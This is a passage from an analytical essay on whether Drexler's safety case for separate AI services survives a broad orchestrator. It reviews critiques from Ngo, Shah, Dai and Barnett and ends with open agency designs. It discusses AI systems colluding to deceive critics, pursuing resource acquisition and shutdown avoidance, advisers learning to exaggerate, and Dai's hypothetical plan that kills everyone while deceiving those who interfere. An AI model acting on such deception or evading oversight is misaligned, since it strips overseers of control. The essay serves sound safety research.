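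Step 4 is false for some people. Directors of large science projects can have interactional expertise in a field without being able to do its research. The step is closer to true for language models, which learn to discuss a subject and to work in it from the same text. Even Orchestrator-8B, which could do little of its services' work, began as a general-purpose model. Engineers can build an orchestrator that understands subjects it can't work in, but the usual way of giving it broad knowledge also gives it broad ability.

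Step 5 is harder to defend, because Drexler's own safety proposals include a broad component. He wanted engineers to train models on news, fiction, legal codes, works of moral philosophy and much else to predict whether people would approve of an action. Other services' plans would have to pass a check by these models. Ideally, he wrote, the models would have general knowledge of the world and be able to reason about causes and effects. A safety case that relies on such models can't also require every component to be narrow.

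The safety case for separate services seems to rest on four claims: each component has limited abilities, people can inspect what passes between components, each component has a bounded task and time horizon, and independent components can check one another. A broad orchestrator affects each claim differently.

### What breadth removes and what it leaves

Drexler gave two reasons to expect components with limited abilities. A system can't use information that it never received, in training or afterward. Abilities also take computing power, so engineers who optimize a system for one task will tend to remove abilities the task doesn't need. Engineers can limit a system further by training it alongside a tool that already has some ability, so that the system doesn't need to develop that ability.

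A broad orchestrator is an exception to the first claim. The services may still be narrow, but their limits no longer restrict the whole system, because the orchestrator can call whichever service has the ability it lacks. Ngo raised this problem in *Comments on CAIS*, arguing that an overseer with its own goals can pursue them through the modules it combines. The remaining safety benefit is a limit on accidents, since a faulty translation service can produce bad translations but can't move money.

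A broad orchestrator weakens inspection much less. Drexler imagined a system that organizes food production. Calls to services that prepare and deliver food would be expected, but a call to a service that synthesizes neurotoxins could trigger a warning. This works however much the orchestrator knows, as long as it can act only through recorded calls. Breadth does undermine a related safeguard. People can work out what a narrow component might know from the inputs it has received, but an orchestrator trained on much of the internet may already know about neurotoxins, so a record of its inputs reveals little about what it knows.

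Inspection also gets harder as systems grow. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work, so programs would have to do most of the reading. And an orchestrator that does more of the work itself sends fewer messages to inspect.

The third claim concerns a component's goals and how far into the future they extend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help it reach the goal. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not give it a longer-term goal.

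A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a bounded task. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A chess engine is harmless because its time and computing power are limited. Engineers can put the same limits on a generalist, so breadth by itself doesn't undermine the third claim.

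The fourth claim depends on the number and variety of AI systems. Drexler argued that they would struggle to collude in deceiving people if there were many of them, they differed in training and purpose, and any one of them could expose the rest. Critics that are copies of one another would give much less protection, as would evaluators that share blind spots.

A broad orchestrator leaves the critics in place but may control them. If it chooses them, writes their briefs and reads their reports, it is like a company that hires its own auditor. Engineers can avoid this by having someone else choose the critics and read their reports. Breadth also makes it harder to limit what a system knows. Drexler wanted each system to receive only the information its task requires, so that it would know little about the others, but a generalist could guess a good deal about them. He answered that a system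 clever enough to infer that potential partners exist would also infer that critics unlike itself exist, and would see that collusion was risky.

So breadth seriously undermines only one of the four claims, though it weakens others. That is enough to reject step 5 as a general statement, provided a broad orchestrator can have a bounded task.

### A translator that knows everything

Drexler addressed the worry that broad knowledge makes a system unsafe. He agreed that restricting what a system knows could help with safety. But some useful tasks need knowledge without any clear limit, and for these he proposed restricting the task instead.

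His example was the expert translator described earlier, which needs broad knowledge because people write about everything from sports to chemistry. Google had trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and researchers found that it represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. A later system had 137 billion parameters, but its task was still to receive one piece of text and return another.

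Drexler also doubted that engineers would divide knowledge neatly, even inside a translator. A module for chemistry textbooks would benefit from what others had learned from mathematics texts, and one for the history of chemistry would draw on modules for chemistry and general history. He expected the boundaries between modules to be soft, and engineers to choose them for efficiency, not to restrict what any part could do. This concedes much of the first claim, and it suggests that an orchestrator with broad knowledge would not have troubled him.

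Translation does not need a formal definition, because the training examples, the scoring and the limits on computing define the task well enough. This matters for orchestration, which would be at least as hard to define formally.

The translator example shows that a system can have broad knowledge without ambition, but translation is an unusually easy case. A translator finishes in seconds, and a person usually reads the result and decides whether to act on it before anything else happens. An orchestrator, by contrast, produces a series of instructions that other systems carry out. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation, and he thought the same kind of broad understanding could create enormous risks if an autonomous corporation used it to maximize profit.

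### When the task is planning

Planning looks like the hardest case for this reply, because a planner has to think about the future and how to change it. Drexler used engineering design as his test case. One component talks to the client and writes an informal description, and another turns this into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. Human engineers organize the work in much the same way. Each component's job ends when it delivers its result, and none of the jobs involves pursuing an overall goal in the world.

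Drexler also considered how to train an AI adviser that recommends plans. Suppose a plan would earn a client $10 million, and the client has a 40% chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after an exaggerated one. If engineers reward the adviser for the client's expected earnings, an honest description scores $4 million and an exaggerated one $9 million, so training encourages exaggeration. If they reward it for what the plan would earn if adopted, both descriptions score $10 million, so exaggeration gains nothing. Drexler preferred the second method, though he warned that advisers competing for clients might still learn to make their advice appealing.

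This method relies on someone other than the planner deciding whether to go ahead. An orchestrator that carries out its own plans has no client to persuade at each step, so the method gives no protection against a bad plan.

Carrying out a plan can also take much longer than writing one. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that an overseer that allocates many services would probably need training on arbitrarily long tasks to carry out and monitor complex plans. Drexler had listed the parts of this job, including consulting users, selecting services, supplying resources and monitoring quality, and held that each could be bounded. Ngo expected him to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

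Dividing a long plan into short jobs doesn't get rid of the long-term goal. Suppose a company gives an orchestrator a 10-year plan but starts a fresh copy every month, with a month's budget and no memory except a written file. No copy has a task longer than a month, but each one reads the file, acts on it and updates it for the next, so the system as a whole still works toward the 10-year goal.

This arrangement helps somewhat because people can read the file, correct it or stop the next copy from starting, which would be harder with a goal inside a neural network. But the system as a whole no longer has a bounded horizon, even though each copy does, and safety depends on somebody reading the file. Drexler acknowledged that linked services might start to behave like an unintended agent, and said that the conditions for avoiding this needed further study.

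Knowledge can therefore stay separate from long-term planning when a planner only proposes plans, or when its plan is short. If an orchestrator keeps acting on a long plan, the third claim fails unless its designers divide the job, and even then the claim depends heavily on inspection.

### Whether the services would stay separate

Even if separating the services works technically, people might not keep them separate. Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

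He gave his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. He also noted that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to put those faculties in one system.

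Companies might also remove people to become more efficient. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice of one AI system or the work of another. The company has no reason to keep the executive, so it connects the systems and gives them a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

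One reply was that people would keep making the important decisions, much as drivers follow a navigation app but ignore it when it sends them down a closed road. Such a quick check need not slow a company much. Ngo answered that the AI would then have the role of today's chief executives, and people the role of today's boards of directors. A board can dismiss an executive, but it has little influence over most of what the executive does.

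TasteVal, the benchmark of AI research tasks, provides some evidence of the pressure Ngo described. In it, a single agent did about as well as a separate planner and programmer at about half the cost. Companies may accept the extra cost of separate roles where separation makes a system easier to check, but the savings give them a reason to merge the roles.

Shah predicted that a unified agent would outperform the services. He based this prediction on computer vision and language processing, where networks trained as a whole had already overtaken systems assembled from parts. The same seemed to be happening in robotics.

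Drexler questioned what it would mean to train a general system as a whole. Driving and witty conversation have different inputs and different measures of success, so there is no single goal to train toward. He also thought components could learn some things better outside any one task. Children chasing balls are rare on roads and common on playgrounds, so a driving system might do better with a separate model of how people behave than with what it learned from driving alone.

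In later correspondence, the two narrowed their disagreement. Shah accepted that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but still expected integrated ones to perform better on any particular task, given enough data and computing power. He also distinguished integration from having long-term goals, and thought that an opaque, integrated system might have only bounded goals. That distinction helps the safety case because, if Shah is right about performance, people lose much of their ability to inspect exchanges, but the tasks could still be bounded.

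Drexler expected a period in which people could use highly capable services to build defenses before anybody created a dangerous agent. In a comment on Shah's summary of Drexler's model, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't join services together into such an agent, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. Shah suggested that Drexler would see little to gain from this, because the agent could do nothing the services couldn't. Dai found that hard to reconcile with how much Drexler had written about defenses against agents.

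Dai then gave the example of someone who asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer, and removes the part that makes plans understandable to people so that machines can carry them out directly. Dai asked why being bounded would stop the service from producing a plan that kills everyone and deceives anybody who might interfere. Shah replied that the deception would be part of the plan, not a goal of the service. He expected this to make the problem easier to find and fix, but said he couldn't explain why. He also agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everybody.

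Dai was right that the services would be easy to join. A short program can run a language model in a loop, pass its requests to tools and return the results. OptAgent and many other systems work roughly this way. Separation therefore lasts only as long as the people running the services want it to, though this doesn't show that agents built this way have dangerous goals.

Dai also argued that some protective services, such as one that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, seem to need general reasoning and so may arrive later than the services that create the risk. A designer who kept every component narrow for safety might leave out the components best able to notice danger.

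### Specialists made from generalists

These debates took place in 2019, just before large language models changed how companies build AI services. In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticized Drexler's account for leaving out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

Barnett's argument was economic. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each task, so that automating 100 tasks would cost $100 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs another $1 billion, the same 100 tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies would then have a strong reason to build the general model first and make specialists from it.

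On this view, specialization mostly lowers running costs. A company might shrink a model that only has to translate, but keep a model as general as possible if it helps run a business. Most services would also be built from a few base models, so a flaw in one could spread through much of the economy. Barnett thought this risk might be roughly offset because a few developers are easier to control than many.

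Drexler published an update the same year and accepted much of this. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models turned out to be a single general technology that could provide many of them. He conceded that this weakened his argument that unified systems would be more complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to create than he had thought. But he still considered it safer to give these models separate, focused roles than to build one powerful agent, and he noted that general ability makes it easier to adapt a model to such a role.

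The economics might not matter if engineers could produce strong models that were truly narrow. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied both training a narrow model from scratch and extracting one from a general model.

To test training from scratch, they gave small neural networks strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular set of four positions contained an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. They trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on a mixture of the hard task and the simple ones, 27 learned the hard task, typically within 200 million examples. A fifth of those examples were of the hard task.

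The networks probably learned the simple tasks first and then combined the four answers, which is much easier than discovering a pattern across 16 positions. If real skills build on one another in this way, a developer may have to train a model broadly even to get a narrow ability. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a large body of text.

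Extracting a narrow model from a broad one had mixed results. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. In many networks the skills were tangled together, and a little retraining restored some ability at the unwanted tasks. The results improved when the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed the connections of unneeded neurons toward zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they removed.

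Michaud and colleagues also cut down a language model with about a billion parameters to specialize it in predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They did not test how much the smaller models could still do outside Python. Their results therefore show that cutting down a model can save computing power, but not that it makes a language model safely narrow.

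In 2026, most agents that engineers call specialists are general-purpose models given a narrow task. OptAgent's cooling and battery specialists run on such models, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were all copies of a single general-purpose model. Chess engines, building simulators and proof checkers are still narrow services, but agents usually call them as tools.

The claim that each component has limited abilities is therefore already false for most agents built on language models. The cause is cheap general training, not the orchestrator's need for prior knowledge, so the claim would be false even if the orchestrator knew nothing. An operator can still limit what a specialist built on a general model receives, which tools it can use and how long it runs. These limits support the claims about inspection and bounded tasks, but they don't remove any of the model's knowledge.

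Shared origins weaken the fourth claim too. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents copied from one base model may be less likely to work at cross-purposes. Although this helps when the agents have to cooperate, it is a disadvantage when one of them is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

### Ways to withhold or divide breadth

Designers who don't want a broad orchestrator in charge have several alternatives, and all of them cost something.

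With a fixed workflow, programmers decide in advance which service runs when, and an ordinary program follows the list. Nothing in the running system needs knowledge of the services' fields, because the programmers have already applied it. This protects the safety case very well, since the system can take only the steps that somebody wrote down, but it also makes the system less flexible. With 11 specialists, there are 11 × 10 × 9 = 990 ways to use three different ones in order, even before counting different settings. Programmers can prepare the common sequences, but an unusual request has to wait for a person, and the program won't detect when a familiar sequence has stopped making sense.

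A human orchestrator keeps the broad knowledge and the decisions with people. Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents in which people's main role is to orchestrate and verify. The most obvious drawback is delay. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must avoid accidents in a split second, too quickly to consult anyone. But Drexler thought speed mattered much less for strategy. American nuclear strategy took years to plan even though it provides for very fast responses, and people could similarly choose a policy slowly and let machines carry it out quickly.

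The other drawback is that few people know enough fields. A human orchestrator would depend on AI advisers for much of the judging and might approve whatever they recommend. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a group of agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts for narrow jobs or physical work. Including people in that way would do little for safety because they would not be in charge.

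Layers of coordinators spread the knowledge out. Suppose 10 coordinators each manage 10 services, and one top coordinator manages those 10 coordinators. The top coordinator needs an outline of the 10 areas but no details of the services. Difficulty arises when services in different groups affect each other. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 services fall within a group. Most pairs will never interact, and designers can group together the services that interact most often. But when a problem crosses groups, either the top coordinator has to understand it or the lower ones have to work it out together.

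Layers also slow things down, and AI systems may not need them as much as companies do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a digital coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly. A developer who kept the layers for safety would then compete with developers who had removed them.

Drexler's later proposal, the open agency model, divides authority but not knowledge. Some models propose several different plans, others criticize and compare them, and people choose one with the critics' help. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while others monitor the results. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a very capable general model could fill any or all of these roles.

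The most direct answer to step 5 is to separate proposing plans from choosing and acting on them. The model that proposes plans can then be as broad as necessary, because it does neither of the other two jobs. Its plans have to be in a form that other components can follow, which makes them easier to inspect, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. This design would help with Dai's cancer example if the critics had broad enough knowledge to recognize what the plan would do.

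Separating the services also requires more model calls. If five models each propose a plan and three critics review each plan, the system makes 20 calls before it acts. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for driving or playing board games, and recommends open agencies for larger jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Using one model in every role would save money but make the critics less independent.

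A stricter design also separates knowing from planning. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency* summarizes a proposal by the researcher Davidad that divides the work into three parts. The first is to learn a model of the world and find out from people which futures they want, the second is to plan against that model, and the third is to act in real time. People could examine the world model before any planner used it. But a planner that relied on the model would miss whatever the model left out, such as the solvent impurity that fouled the reactor in the earlier example, so whoever built the model would need very broad knowledge.

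### General ability without a general component

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against building AGI, instead draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI. AI that lacks this combination can be a tool that people control. He thinks nobody should build AGI in this sense until there is a guarantee that it is secure.

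By Aguirre's standard, whether a broad orchestrator is acceptable depends on how much it can do without asking, since it is already general and probably intelligent. A planner that only proposes actions would have little autonomy, while one that runs a business for months would have a lot. This standard is consistent with Drexler's view that knowledge alone is not the danger, but it is stricter than his view about an orchestrator that acts on its own plans, even if each step is short.

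Applying the standard to one component at a time could miss an ability that only the group has. In the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, no single agent has to be general, and there may be no clear moment when general ability emerges. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also recommend keeping such groups in a controlled environment, where people approve important outputs before they affect anything outside.

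Two papers share Reid and colleagues' concern that individually safe agents may not be safe together. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of agents that damage shared resources to get materials faster. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system once agents delegate to one another and combine their abilities.

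Limiting what the orchestrator knows may not be enough to save the safety case. If a fixed program connected a planner, a programmer and a service that spends money, the combined system could be general and autonomous even though the connecting program knew nothing. An operator who tested only that program would find it harmless.
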